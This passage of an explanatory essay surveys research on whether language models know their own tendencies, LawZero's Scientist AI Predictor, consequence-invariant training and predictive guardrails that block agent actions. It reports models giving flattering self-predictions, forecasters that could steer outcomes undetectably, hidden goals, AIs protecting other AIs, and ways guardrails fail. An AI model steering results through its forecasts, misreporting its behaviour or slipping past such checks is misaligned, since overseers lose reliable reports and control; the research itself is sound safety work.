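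Later researchers have questioned how much this shows. *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language* (2025) points out that a model may predict itself better than another model predicts it simply because the two differ. According to *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), the same work found that models' judgements about whether sentences were grammatical matched their own probabilities no better than they matched other models'. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) accepts that models predict themselves better than they predict others, but attributes this to each model's own learned concepts and doesn't take it as evidence that a model is aware of its own processing. Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, agree that self-simulation would explain Binder's results without any such awareness. They also re-examined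 tests in which models seemed to predict labels derived from their own internal states, and found that simple classifiers given only the input did as well.

*Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI* (2025) argues that a self-report counts as introspection only if the model does better than another model given the same information. Blandfort and Pawar (2026), in *Strangers to Themselves*, applied this kind of control on a much larger scale, to twelve models and nine tests of behaviour such as lying under pressure and giving up a correct answer when a user objects. They measured how often each model did these things in different conditions, such as different school subjects, and checked how well its predictions correlated with those rates. A correlation of 1 would be perfect, and 0 would be no better than chance.

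| Source of the prediction | Average correlation with the model's behaviour |
|---|---|
| The model, about itself, from a description of the situation | 0.04 |
| The model, about itself, after seeing the exact test questions | 0.24 |
| The model, about AI agents in general, after seeing the questions | 0.28 |
| Other models, each about itself, after seeing the questions | 0.35 |
| The average measured behaviour of the other models | 0.53 |

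Asking a model about itself therefore gave no better a forecast than asking it about AI in general, but the answer was more flattering. The rates of harmful behaviour that models predicted for themselves from a description were 15 percentage points lower than the rates they predicted for a generic AI agent. Newer and larger models did not show detectably better self-knowledge, although the comparison was too imprecise to rule out a small improvement.

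Blandfort and Pawar also repeated Binder's training. It raised a newer Llama model's accuracy about single answers from 45.8% to 73.6%, but the correlation for its general tendencies only rose from 0.18 to 0.19. When they trained models on records of their own tendencies, the training changed the tendencies too. A model that learned to say it agrees with users 30% of the time might now agree 40% of the time, so its report would partly describe its behaviour before the training. The developers could measure it again and retrain it, but they would be looking for a self-consistent forecast, as the coin's forecaster was. The difficulty seems to depend on the model. One round of training hardly changed the behaviour of a model called Gemma and brought it close to a self-consistent forecast, but Llama's behaviour changed about five times as much.

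### A choice in progress or a disposition

Blandfort and Pawar asked models about their dispositions, as the bed and breakfast owner might ask how often her guest has toast. The models had no advantage over an outsider on these questions. Binder and colleagues asked about a single answer. If the models simulated it, they worked out what they would do by going through the task, a little as the diner answers the waiter by thinking about the wines. But the task was hypothetical, and the model gave the actual answer in another session. Neither study observed a model forecasting an answer while writing it.

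Asvin G. and Lindsey gave Llama 3.1 70B prompts such as "Think of a food and explain why you find it interesting", and sampled fifty answers to each. The pretrained version wrote about many different foods. The post-trained version, which had been trained further as an assistant, wrote about far fewer. When the researchers started its answer with "Haggis is", its predictions of the next words were less certain than when the user had asked about haggis. This suggests that it had already settled on another food before writing the first word.

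The model could also report that someone else had started its answer. To find out how, the researchers waited until it had finished the answer, then replaced its internal record of the user's question with the record of a question about haggis. The model then stopped reporting the inserted opening. A similar swap after an answer the model had written freely could make it report an insertion that had never happened, in all eight subjects they tried. Its reports seem to depend on comparing the text with a stored plan. If so, the model has some access to what it planned to write, but the plan looks more like a decision already made than one still being made. Both forms of the crowding-out thesis are compatible with knowing a decision already made.

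### Predicting a character or producing results

One view is that such a model only predicts a character who chooses. In *The Persona Selection Model*, Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) propose that pretraining teaches a language model to simulate many characters, and that post-training selects and refines one of them, the Assistant. On this view, when a chatbot recommends the white wine, the model has forecast what the Assistant would recommend. Blandfort and Pawar's results fit this well, since a model playing a stock character would describe AI assistants in general when asked about itself. The view also fits Asvin G. and Lindsey's finding that a pretrained Llama was about equally certain of the next word whether it was reading its own text or another model's.

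But the diner can still order something other than what the friend forecasts, while the Assistant has no way to decide except through the model's forecast. If the forecast gives the white 0.9, the program will write "white" nine times in ten, and there is no independent Assistant whose choice could prove the forecast wrong. So even if the character view is right about how the model works, the model does more than observe the choice.

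The other answer is that post-training rewards results, and so selects outputs for their effects. Douglas and colleagues give a small example of how a predictor can change in this way. A player chooses a diamond or a heart three times. Three diamonds always win, any sequence that starts with a heart wins half the time, and everything else loses. A model learns from players who choose at random, and the researchers then ask it for the moves that winners make. Random players who start with a diamond win only a quarter of the time, because most of them go on to choose a heart. Only a third of the winners started with a diamond, so the model starts with one only a third of the time. Yet it would always win after starting with a diamond, because every winner who did so chose two more. The model in effect wrongly predicts that its later moves will be random, whereas White's caller may well be correct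 in predicting that he will be cruel to his mother.

Now suppose the developers keep only the games that the model wins, train it to predict those, and repeat. The share of games it starts with a diamond rises from 1/3 to 1/2, 2/3, 4/5 and 8/9, approaching 1. In every round the model only learns to predict text, but the developers choose that text by its results. If they changed the rules so that three diamonds lost, the same training would lead the model to hearts. The model and its training together therefore pass the test for an outcome-seeking system. Douglas and colleagues prove that repeated training of this kind leads to the best possible play in any game with a fixed number of moves and a simple win or loss. When their model moved first at noughts and crosses against a random opponent, two rounds of training raised its average score from 0.71 to 0.83, counting a draw as half a win.

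Experiments on larger models are harder to interpret. Asvin G. and Lindsey found that post-trained models' forecasts had three to four times lower entropy, meaning they were less spread out, when the models were continuing their own text rather than another model's. They followed one model, OLMo-3, through its training. The difference was essentially absent after pretraining. It appeared when the model learned to imitate example answers, but only in text labeled as the assistant's. It spread to text without that label when the developers trained the model on preferences between answers, and grew again when they rewarded it for correct answers. This is good evidence that a post-trained model treats its own text differently from other text, but weaker evidence that it seeks outcomes, because the effect began with imitation, before any reward for results. The tests also used simple prompts and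 models well behind the best of their time.

Sinha and colleagues found that models trained by reinforcement learning to reason before answering were unaffected by mistakes in their history, but the cause is again uncertain. Rewarding success may have taught the models to aim at the right answer instead of the most likely continuation. However, the researchers had also removed the reasoning from earlier turns. That could explain the result too, because ordinary models also improved when they no longer saw their earlier answers.

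The two answers are compatible, because the first describes what the model computes and the second explains why training produced that computation. Developers who reward an assistant for results may get a character who is good at producing them. Anthropic's *persona selection model* leaves open whether post-training also gives a model its own goals, beyond writing plausible text and separate from those of any character. It also notes that developers greatly increased post-training during 2025, and that models may become less like characters as this continues.

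## The Scientist AI Predictor

Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of modern AI, thinks that both stages of a language model's training can give it goals that nobody chose. Pretraining teaches the model to imitate writers who have their own goals, and post-training rewards answers for their effects. In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025) proposed a system called Scientist AI that would learn to explain its data instead of imitating or pleasing people. Bengio founded LawZero, a non-profit in Montreal, to build it.

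In a formal argument from July 2026, Bengio and colleagues claim that the system's central part, the Predictor, could forecast what agents will do and what its own answers will lead to without being an agent that seeks outcomes itself. *The Scientist AI* (Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) treats this kind of agency as a matter of degree, which depends on what a system is able to do, whether it prefers some outcomes to others, and how intelligent it is. LawZero wants a system that is highly intelligent but can do little and has no preference among outcomes.

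### The probability that a statement is true

The Predictor takes a statement y and a context x and returns the probability that y is true given x, written Q(y | x). LawZero's *The Case for Scientist AI* gives the example "It will rain in Montreal on 1 January 2030", with a probability of 0.05. A language model given the same sentence would instead produce probabilities for the next word. The interviewer Robert Wiblin describes the aim as replacing "What would a human say next?" with "What is probably true?"

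The right answer, for training purposes, is a Bayesian posterior. The developers start with a prior, P₀, which spreads probability over possible causal models of the world and gives more to those with shorter descriptions. They then condition it on a fixed dataset Dₙ of n observations:

Pₙ(y | x) = P₀(y | x, Dₙ)

Models that explain the data well gain probability, and the others lose it. The training objective is zero only when Q equals Pₙ for every question. Bengio and colleagues call such a Predictor "honest", meaning that its answers depend on the prior and the data, not on the effects the answers would have. An honest answer can still be wrong, for instance because there is little data.

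Each question has a single right answer as long as its context x is possible. If x has probability 0, the posterior is 0 divided by 0, and any answer would satisfy the training objective. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* treats this as a safety problem, because a system with hidden goals could choose answers that influence its readers. The remedy is to reject questions that contradict themselves or the data.

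People write things that are false, so the developers label the text in the dataset. They state measurements, the results of running code and proven theorems as facts, and record nearly everything else as "someone said x", with the source and date. An opinion such as "Red is the best color" is neither true nor false, but it is a fact that a certain person said it.

Labels let the Predictor weigh a claim by its source. Suppose a wine merchant's leaflet states that a vineyard uses no pesticides, and the Predictor would otherwise give this a probability of ½. If the merchant is careful, and would print the claim 80% of the time if it were true and 10% of the time if it were false, the probability that it is true becomes

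(0.5 × 0.8) / (0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.1) = 0.89

If the merchant would print the leaflet 90% of the time either way, the probability stays at ½, and a thousand more copies would not change it. Fornasiere and colleagues make the same point about an internet flooded with the sentence "the Earth is flat". A language model trained on that text would tend to repeat the sentence, whereas the Predictor would learn more about the people who write it.

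The labels are also meant to stop the Predictor from picking up human drives. *AI Safety* suggests that imitation may explain why some AI systems have broken safety rules to protect other AIs. In the labelled data, a sentence such as "I must not let them shut me down" is evidence about its writer, and training does not reward the Predictor for writing similar sentences.

Users will ask whether x is true, but most of the data record only that somebody said x. Bengio and colleagues therefore add a second network, the Explainer, which proposes unobserved facts that might explain a record. When the record is "A wrote x", the proposals must include "x is true", and the Predictor has to give that a probability. They assume, with arguments but no proof, that this will teach the Predictor what "true" means even in subjects where nearly all its data are testimony. If the assumption fails, "x is true"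 could come to mean something like "a respectable source would say x", and the Predictor would be imitating people. Developers could look for this by checking whether the Predictor gives paraphrases and translations of a claim the same probability.

### What would follow from each answer

People will read the Predictor's answers and act on them, so it faces the same problem as the founder's oracle. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* acknowledges that even a purely predictive system might be free to choose among self-fulfilling prophecies. The paper suggests, among other things, asking what would happen if the answer had no influence. For the founder, this has the same drawback as a counterfactual oracle.

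The 2026 design instead treats the release of a forecast as an intervention. For any number q, the Predictor can estimate

Q(success | the founder's case, do(release q))

which is its estimate of the reaction function g(q). In Heitzig's example with three self-consistent forecasts, the correct answer is 0.31 if q is 0.4 and 0.9 if q is 0.9. Each of these questions has one right answer even though the question "Will she succeed?" seemed to have three. Fornasiere and colleagues would train the system only on questions of this form, in which the answer it might actually give doesn't matter.

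As in the game with two doors, the "do" marks the forecast as set from outside. Releasing the forecast may change the Predictor's estimates about the future, but not about the past.

It is less clear how the Predictor would learn what people do after reading its forecasts, since a fixed dataset contains few examples of this. Bengio and colleagues suggest adding small artificial cases in which a forecast affects the result. They also require that the processes that produce future events have operated in the past, so that the Predictor can learn about the founder's investors from how investors have reacted to analysts. Those reactions may be a poor guide if investors come to trust the Predictor far more than they trusted analysts. Fornasiere and colleagues call the accuracy of such estimates an open problem.

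### The choice moves to the Scaffold

The Predictor doesn't decide which forecast the founder sees. A separate program, the Scaffold, calls the Predictor, decides what to release and may release nothing. Only at this point does the design require a forecast to be self-consistent:

q = Q(y | x, do(release q))

If no number satisfies this, the Scaffold can release the one that comes closest. For Bob, who does the opposite of whatever he reads, that number is 0.5. Bob certainly doesn't act when he reads 0.5, so even the best available forecast is off by 0.5.

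If several numbers satisfy it, the Scaffold has to pick one by "explicit, audited criteria". Bengio and colleagues allow the Scaffold to prefer the forecast that makes some harmful event least likely. Four months earlier, Fornasiere and colleagues had suggested a rule that ignores consequences, such as picking the forecast that is least definite about the future. The founder's prospects depend heavily on which rule the developers write.

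| The Scaffold's rule | Forecast it releases | Her chance of success |
|---|---|---|
| Commit to as little as possible (the forecast nearest ½) | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Make it least likely that investors lose their money | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Make it least likely that her product causes an accident | 0.1 | 0.1 |

(The last row assumes that the product can only cause accidents if the company survives to sell it.)

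The design therefore moves the choice into the Scaffold, with the advantage that, as with Heitzig's rule, other people can read how it is made. But a Scaffold that follows either of the last two rules selects its output for its effects. If releasing 0.1 led to more accidents than releasing 0.9, the Scaffold following the accident rule would release 0.9 instead. By the test of changing the effects, the Predictor and Scaffold together are outcome-seeking to that extent, even if the Predictor alone is not. Bengio and colleagues accept this, and want any agency in the system to be in code that people can inspect. The rule that ignores consequences is not outcome-seeking by this test, although it determines the founder's future just as much.

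Inspecting the Scaffold isn't enough, however, because it gets the reaction function only from the Predictor's estimates. Suppose the Predictor wrongly estimated that releasing 0.8 or 0.9 would give the founder a 0.5 chance, and made similar errors for nearby numbers. The Scaffold would then release 0.1 as the only self-consistent forecast, and an auditor would see the program following its rule correctly. The case for the design's safety therefore depends on the reasons for thinking that training won't produce a Predictor with such errors.

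### Training that ignores consequences

LawZero illustrates the danger with a footballer on Brazil's World Cup team who wants to forecast the result accurately. The footballer can forecast that Brazil will lose and then play badly to make the forecast come true. Training is consequence-invariant if it never rewards or selects a model for what its released outputs would bring about. A Predictor trained this way gains nothing by making its own forecasts come true.

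Bengio and colleagues apply this to the whole training process, including decisions that developers might not think of as training. Developers usually save several versions of a model and keep the best one. They may compare the versions on the fixed dataset, but not on how accurate their forecasts were after people read them. Comparing them on that accuracy would favour versions that made the world easier to predict, as population-based training did in the experiments of Krueger and colleagues.

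The Predictor may still learn about consequences. It can get a worse score for misjudging what would follow from releasing a forecast of 0.9, but not for causing something bad by releasing it. Developers may also add the results of earlier forecasts to a later training dataset as ordinary observations. The founder's forecaster reached the honest 0.8 through this kind of retraining.

Developers may not let those results influence which Predictor they build next. This rule is hard to follow for any organisation with users. If LawZero dropped a version because hospitals had done badly with its advice, it would be selecting Predictors by their consequences, though much more weakly than reinforcement learning does.

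Bengio and colleagues also give a mathematical version of the requirement. It considers any swap of possible futures that leaves the past and the prior probabilities unchanged, such as swapping heads and tails for every coin that people will toss next year. A Predictor is consequence-invariant if its answers stay the same when the futures and the questions are both swapped. The posterior Pₙ passes this test because it depends only on the prior and past data, which the swap doesn't change. A Predictor that preferred heads, and skewed its answers to make heads more likely, would fail.

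### A walk that follows its forecast

In the paper's main example, a number moves one step to the right or left at each turn. Before each turn, the system releases a forecast of the chance that the number will move right. If the forecast is between 1/4 and 3/4, it becomes the true chance. A lower forecast makes the chance 1/4, and a higher one makes it 3/4. Every forecast from 1/4 to 3/4 is therefore self-consistent, and the condition at release gives no reason to prefer one to another.

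A forecaster could use this freedom to steer. Suppose the number starts at 0 and the forecaster is steering it to 10. It forecasts 3/4 whenever the number is below 10, 1/4 whenever it is above, and 1/2 at 10 itself. Below 10, the number moves right by half a step per turn on average, so it reaches 10 after an average of 20 turns. If the forecast were always 1/2, the number would have less than a 3% chance of reaching 10 within 20 turns. Once steered to 10, the number spends about 93% of its time within two steps of it. Checking the forecasts against the results would not reveal the steering, because the number does move right three quarters of the time when the forecast is 3/4.

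Consequence-invariance rules out this kind of steering by a mirror symmetry. The example assumes that, under the prior, the coin tosses behind the steps and the forecasts that the system might release are as likely as their mirror images. Swapping left and right everywhere then leaves the prior unchanged. The mirror image of a step right from 5 is a step left from −5, so an invariant Predictor must give the two the same probability. For any position z,

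Q(right | z) = Q(left | −z) = 1 − Q(right | −z)

If b(z) is the amount by which the forecast exceeds ½, then b(−z) = −b(z), so the forecast at zero must be ½. In the table below, a strategy is allowed only if its forecasts at opposite positions add up to 1.

| Position | Steering to 10 | Steering to 0 | Steering to 10 or −10, whichever is nearer |
|---|---|---|---|
| −15 | 3/4 | 3/4 | 3/4 |
| −5 | 3/4 | 3/4 | 1/4 |
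| 0 | 3/4 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| 5 | 3/4 | 1/4 | 3/4 |
| 15 | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1/4 |

Steering to 10 fails at 0, and also at 5 and −5, where the forecasts add up to 1.5. Bengio and colleagues point out that steering to 0 passes everywhere, because 0 is its own mirror image. The last column also passes, so an invariant forecaster could drive the number away from 0 and keep it near 10 or −10, as long as it left the choice between the two to chance. If 0 stood for a disaster, or if 10 and −10 both did, the symmetry would give no protection.

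More symmetries give more protection. In a second version, the positions form a ring, like the hours on a clock, and a random spin after deployment decides the starting point. Turning the clock face also leaves the prior unchanged, so the forecast must be the same at every hour. The forecaster might push the hand steadily round, but it couldn't make the hand settle at any particular hour.

Most things people ask about have much less symmetry than a clock. A start-up that succeeds hires staff, pays tax and attracts competitors, so nobody can swap success and failure without changing the rest of the world. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that the strength of the protection depends on how many such symmetries the Predictor's questions can express, but they don't analyse the number.

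Bengio and colleagues require only the training process to be invariant, meaning that it must treat a Predictor and its mirror image alike. They don't expect a real Predictor to be perfectly invariant, since a network that is still learning will make lopsided errors. An invariant training process could still produce a forecaster that steers to 10. If the untrained networks were equally likely to lean either way, it would produce one that steers to −10 just as often. Bengio and colleagues need a separate argument about how rare such forecasters are to show that neither is likely.

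### How likely a dangerous Predictor is

In that argument, the designers choose a harmful event H, such as the system escaping human oversight. The argument compares a policy of releasing the Predictor's answers, except those a guardrail withholds as too risky, with a policy of never answering. A Predictor is dangerous if the log-odds of H are higher under the first policy than under the second by more than a threshold, A_safe. For instance, if H has a 1 in 1,000 chance when the system never answers and a 1 in 100 chance when it does, the log-odds rise by about 2.3. These chances come from the posterior Pₙ, so "dangerous" means dangerous as far as an ideal reasoner with the same data could tell.

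Now sort all possible Predictors into narrow bands according to their training loss, which measures how far they are from Pₙ. The safety theorem states that at every step of training

P(the Predictor is dangerous) ≤ C_bad × R_shell

R_shell is the largest fraction of randomly initialised networks in any band that would be dangerous before any training. C_bad is the most that training can multiply the dangerous fraction within a band. If at most one network in a billion were dangerous in every band, and training raised that share at most a thousandfold, the chance of ending up with a dangerous Predictor would be at most one in a million.

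The proof is short. In each band, the dangerous fraction is at most R_shell before training, and training multiplies it by at most C_bad, so afterwards it is at most C_bad × R_shell. The overall chance is an average over the bands, so the same limit applies. The usefulness of this limit therefore depends almost entirely on whether C_bad and R_shell are small, which Bengio and colleagues argue but do not prove.

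They expect R_shell to be tiny because serious harm would take many coordinated mistakes. In their example, the Predictor checks a mental-health chatbot's replies, and H is severe harm to 100 initially healthy users. Suppose this would require the Predictor to pass 100 dangerous replies for each user, or 10,000 in all, and that one network in a hundred makes any given mistake. If the mistakes were independent, the fraction of networks making all of them would be 0.01¹⁰⁰⁰⁰, or 10⁻²⁰⁰⁰⁰.

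Bengio and colleagues offer this figure only as an illustration, and the theorem doesn't assume independence. But the figure is reassuring almost entirely because it does assume independence. A network that underrated the harm done by flattery might pass all 10,000 replies because of that one misconception. If one network in a hundred had it, the dangerous fraction would be 0.01. Bengio and colleagues reply that such a misconception would clash with what else the Predictor has learned and so raise its loss. That is plausible for a crude error but less so for a subtle one about a subject with sparse data.

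Consequence-invariance enters through C_bad. Since nothing in training rewards a Predictor for causing H, training has no direct reason to seek out the dangerous networks in a band. It could still favour them by accident, if some feature that training responds to happened to go along with being dangerous. An appendix separates these influences. For a single band, it limits the chance of a dangerous Predictor to

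exp(K + K₀ + log N − dΨ)

K measures how much the features that training responds to reveal about which networks are dangerous, K₀ measures how strongly the random starting networks are already biased towards danger, and N is the number of different patterns of error that would cause the harm. The last term, dΨ, measures how rare those patterns are. Because d is roughly the enormous number of questions the Predictor can answer, Bengio and colleagues expect dΨ to outweigh the other terms. They note that Ψ could become very small if many networks can make the dangerous errors with little effect on their loss. The single misconception about flattery might be such an error.

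Nobody can measure C_bad or R_shell directly. Random networks are almost never as accurate as trained ones, so sampling them reveals little about the bands where a finished Predictor would be. Testers could train many Predictors and search for dangerous ones with similar losses. Finding several would refute the claim that R_shell is small, but the claim could still be false if they found none.

A simpler result holds whether or not C_bad is small. With enough computing power, the Predictor approaches Pₙ, so if Pₙ would be safe behind the guardrail, the Predictor eventually will be too. But all training stops before that limit, and the result gives no assurance about a Predictor at that stage. Both results also leave open whether Pₙ itself would be safe. The designers would have to check this separately, because many releases that each add an acceptable amount of risk could together add an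 unacceptable amount.

### Predictors inside agents

The theorem covers only harm that arises from hidden goals in a single Predictor. Bengio and colleagues exclude harm from deliberate misuse, attacks through cleverly written questions, interactions between several Predictors, and mistakes caused by too little data or computing power. They also assume that nobody has chosen the prior or the data to steer the result. They don't claim that an agent built on top of the Predictor would be safe.

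Leaving out agents is important because they are easy to build. A model that only rates chess moves becomes a chess player once someone plays whichever move it rates highest. The model itself hasn't changed, which suggests that the line between predicting and acting is less sharp than the proposal makes it seem.

A defender can answer that the test of changing the effects still separates the two, because a truthful Predictor gives the same answer to a question of fact whatever its readers intend to do with it, apart from questions about its own influence. This seems right, but it doesn't make the combination any safer. The question "Which move is most likely to win?" already includes the goal of winning, and a true answer serves that goal as well as a scheming agent's answer would. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* accepts that asking the system for plans of action could bring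 back many of the dangers of agents, even if nobody trained it with rewards. It also says the system must start afresh with each question, because feeding its answers and new observations back into it would turn it into an agent.

If a system that only answers questions can't compete, developers will want to turn it into an agent. Useful AI has to run experiments, search for information and use tools. Bengio and colleagues reply that the Scaffold can do these things under explicit rules, without changes to the Predictor. Under their rules, a tool may help the Predictor answer a question it has been given, but nobody may train the Predictor to steer the world through its use of tools. They leave the design of a full agent to later work. Training without rewards may also need far more computing power to reach the same ability, and a much larger network may have more room for goals to arise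 by accident. Whether that would cancel out the benefit of avoiding rewards is an empirical question.

Another objection is that the Predictor might contain a goal-seeking process that no one put there. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* answers that a theory of the world with a hidden agenda takes longer to describe, which lowers its prior probability. Ten extra bits would cut that probability by a factor of 2¹⁰, or 1,024. But a Predictor already has to describe many agents to forecast what people do, so adding one more might not take many bits. The 2026 paper relies more on making the system show its reasons. The Explainer states them in ordinary language and the Predictor gives each one a probability, so a false conclusion should need a visibly weak step. Bengio and colleagues concede that this wouldn't reveal beliefs that the network can't put into words.

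*AI Safety* therefore treats Scientist AI as one part of a larger arrangement that also needs independent checks and operational controls. LawZero says the Predictor's training should produce "neither sycophant nor schemer", but concedes that the result would not be a saint either, since a Predictor can estimate whether an action breaks a moral principle without caring whether anyone follows it.

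The 2026 paper makes its case by argument and doesn't report on a trained Predictor. It describes what data labelling must achieve but gives no finished method for it, and it leaves testing the main assumptions to future work. Fornasiere and colleagues wrote in March 2026 that the work was under way and that they planned to test each part at increasing scale. According to Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check*, published in November 2026, LawZero plans to demonstrate its first working products in 2027. These will first be used to check the actions of AI systems such as Claude and Gemini and block any action that seems too dangerous.

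## A guardrail whose forecast decides whether an action happens

An AI agent can't ignore a guardrail the way the founder can ignore an oracle. Before the agent acts, the guardrail estimates how likely the proposed action is to cause harm, and a fixed rule blocks the action if the estimate is above a threshold. The forecast and the rule together determine whether the action happens, so the forecast affects whether the predicted harm can occur.

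*JANUS* (Xiong, Hao and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that has set up a computer to calculate the lighting in a 3D scene. The agent is then asked to prepare the same computer to train a model, and it plans to install a newer graphics driver that would break the lighting software. Suppose a guardrail with a harm threshold of 0.01 has to judge this update. The chance of harm is 0.3 if the guardrail allows the update and 0 if it blocks it.

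### The question the guardrail has to answer

If the guardrail reports the overall probability that the software will break, no report is correct. The probability is 0.3 if the guardrail reports 0.01 or less, because the update is then released, and 0 if it reports anything higher, because the update is then blocked. Bob's reaction to forecasts jumped in the same way, but the jump here comes from the threshold rather than from rebellion.

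In Bob's case, the Scaffold could output the forecast that came closest to being right, but that would be a bad rule for a guardrail. Suppose a guardrail blocks any update whose reported risk is above 0.01, and an update has a 0.015 chance of causing harm if released. A report of 0.01 would release the update and be off by 0.005. Any report that blocked it would be off by more than 0.01, because a blocked update causes no harm. The guardrail would therefore release an update whose risk is above the threshold.

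Scoring the guardrail on what happens afterwards has the opposite fault. An update with a 0.005 chance of harm should pass, and an honest report has an expected squared error of about 0.005. If the guardrail reports 0.011 instead, it blocks the update and its squared error is about 0.0001. The guardrail would learn to block actions that the threshold permits, because the results of a blocked action are easier to predict.

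A self-consistent report does exist if the verdict is random. Say the guardrail reports q and then releases the update with probability 1 − q. The chance of harm is 0.3 × (1 − q), so the report is right if

q = 0.3 × (1 − q), which gives q = 0.3/1.3 ≈ 0.23

The 0.23 is no guide to whether to release the update, because it combines how dangerous the update is with how likely the guardrail is to allow it. The guardrail would let this update through 77% of the time. If an update were certain to cause harm, the guardrail would still let it through half the time.

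The guardrail should instead estimate how likely harm is if it releases the update:

P(harm | do(release)) = 0.3

This answer doesn't depend on the threshold or the verdict. The rule blocks the update because 0.3 is above the threshold of 0.01. The overall probability of harm is then 0. This is consistent with the forecast of 0.3, which is the probability of harm if the update goes ahead.

Levi and Spohn made the same distinction. They let a deliberator have credences about what would follow from each option, and objected only to credences in the options themselves. To calculate the overall probability of harm, the guardrail would need a probability for its own verdict. Spohn objected that such a probability is useless, whereas the problem here is that it makes the calculation circular. An observer who knew the guardrail's rule and its estimate could easily predict the verdict.

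The "do" is needed because a reliable guardrail never releases such updates, which would leave an ordinary conditional probability undefined.

A guardrail that learns from experience also needs records of actions that nobody blocked. In *ProbGuard*, Wang and Wei (2025) built a monitor for household robots and self-driving cars. Before deployment, they ran the robot many times, recorded facts such as whether the stove was on and whether the robot was in the kitchen, and counted how often each situation led to each of the others. In their example, 31 of the 184 recorded steps from "stove off, robot in kitchen" led to "stove on", a probability of about 17%. The monitor chains these probabilities to calculate the chance that the robot will stay safe from any given point, and intervenes if that chance falls below a threshold.

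Because the runs took place before the monitor was in use, its forecasts describe what will happen if it doesn't intervene. Wang and Wei list updating the model during deployment as future work, but this could bring the original problem back. In one of their examples, the robot is about to leave the kitchen with the stove on, and its chance of staying safe is 86%, below the 90% threshold. Suppose the monitor's warnings raise that chance to 98%. A model retrained on runs with those warnings would forecast 98%, so the monitor would stop giving them and the danger would return.

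### When the estimates disagree

*Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) studies guardrails that use the conditional question. The simplest rejects an action if the probability of harm given that action is above a threshold. This probability is an average over all the theories that might explain the data, so it can be low even when one of them implies a serious risk. Suppose one theory about the driver has a 90% probability and implies a 0.001 chance of harm, while another has a 10% probability and implies a 0.05 chance. The average is 0.0059, so the guardrail releases the update.

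The paper's more cautious guardrail uses the highest estimate from any plausible theory, here 0.05, and blocks the update. A theory is plausible if its probability is at least a chosen fraction of the combined probability of itself and every likelier theory. The second theory counts if that fraction is 5%, but not if it is 20%. The paper proves that with a small enough fraction, the highest estimate is very unlikely ever to fall below the true probability of harm, as long as the true theory is among the candidates.

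Bengio and colleagues tested how the size of the share affects the guardrail in a simulated game. An agent chose among ten actions on each of up to 25 turns, and the game "exploded" if any reward was too high. Over 10,000 games, a very small share led to few explosions but also little reward, because the guardrail rejected almost every action. A share close to 100% led to frequent explosions.

Even a guardrail that used the true theory allowed many explosions when its threshold was 0.1. It evaluated each action separately, and 25 actions that each have a 0.1 chance of causing harm have a 93% chance of causing harm at least once. With a threshold of 0.01, that chance could still reach 22%.

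Heitzig briefly suggests a third possible verdict for a guardrail that has a range of estimates. It would release, abstain or defer, depending on the top of the range. One way to fill in the details, with a threshold of 0.01, is this:

| Range of estimates | Verdict |
|---|---|
| 0.001 to 0.005 | Release |
| 0.2 to 0.4 | Abstain |
| 0.001 to 0.05 | Defer to a person |

The driver update belongs in the last row because the theories place it on different sides of the threshold. The average would release it, and the cautious rule would block it. The founder's oracle reported a range because several forecasts could come true, whereas the guardrail reports one because nobody knows enough about the driver.

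### Harm compared with doing nothing

In the Scientist AI paper, Bengio and colleagues compare the risk of releasing an output with the risk of abstaining. The guardrail calculates

excess = logit P(H | do(release)) − logit P(H | do(abstain))

where H is the harmful event and logit p is the log-odds, ln(p/(1 − p)). It withholds the output if the excess reaches a limit set by the designers. With a limit of 0.5, this rule can disagree with a fixed threshold of 0.01 in both directions.

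| Chance of harm if blocked | Chance of harm if released | Excess log-odds | Verdict on the excess | Verdict on a fixed threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.42 | Release | Block |
| 0.0001 | 0.001 | 2.30 | Block | Release |

The comparison keeps the guardrail from blocking an action because of dangers that exist anyway. But the first action adds 0.01 to the chance of harm and the second adds only 0.0009, so the rule allows the action with about eleven times the expected damage. Because log-odds measure how many times more likely the harm becomes, the rule is very sensitive to rare disasters and tolerant in situations that are already dangerous.

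If the guardrail blocks the driver update, the chance of harm is 0, so its log-odds are minus infinity. Bengio and colleagues avoid the infinite value by replacing any probability below some small number ε with ε. If ε is 0.001, the excess for the update is −0.85 − (−6.91) = 6.06, far over the limit.

The value of ε can decide whether the guardrail blocks an action. Suppose an action has a 0.0001 chance of causing harm if released and none if blocked. If ε is 0.001, the rule treats both probabilities as 0.001, so the excess is 0 and the action passes. If ε is 0.000001, the excess is 4.6 and the guardrail blocks the action. Whenever blocking is completely safe, ε in effect sets the threshold, and the paper does not specify its value.

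The rule also assumes that abstaining is the cautious choice. Bengio and colleagues say that other cases need separate analysis, and that a guardrail for an agent needs a conservative default action. The choice of default can change whether the guardrail lets the robot leave the kitchen. Suppose there is a 0.14 chance of a fire if the robot leaves with the stove on. If the default is to freeze without turning off the stove or calling for help, the chance might be 0.2. The excess is then −0.43, and the guardrail lets the robot leave. If the default is to switch off the stove first, the chance might be 0.01. The excess is then 2.78, and the guardrail stops the robot from leaving with the stove on.

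### Whether the forecasts make agents safer

Several groups have built guardrails of this kind for language-model agents, mostly in 2026. *Predictive Safety Guardrails Do Not Always Make LLM Agents Safer* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) compared three arrangements: the agent had no forecast, could ask for a forecast and ignore it, or had to submit each action to a guardrail that could send it back for revision.

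On digital office work, the blocking guardrail improved the safety scores of all four models tested, by between 3 and 10 points out of 100. The optional forecast improved two scores and lowered the other two. On household tasks, blocking raised the share of tasks confirmed as completed safely for only one of the four models. Blocking used about six times as many tokens as having no guardrail on the office work, and three times as many on the household tasks.

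The forecasts were often poor, especially about later steps. Their overall accuracy could still look good because most actions are safe. If 5 actions in 100 are risky, a forecaster that calls every action safe is 95% accurate but misses all five risky ones.

Zhao and colleagues then replaced the forecasts with bad ones to test whether the agent's safety depended on the forecasts' content. The scores below are for one model, Qwen3.5-27B, on the office work.

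| Guardrail | Safety score | Task completion score |
|---|---|---|
| None | 76.8 | 83.6 |
| Normal forecasts | 85.1 | 82.4 |
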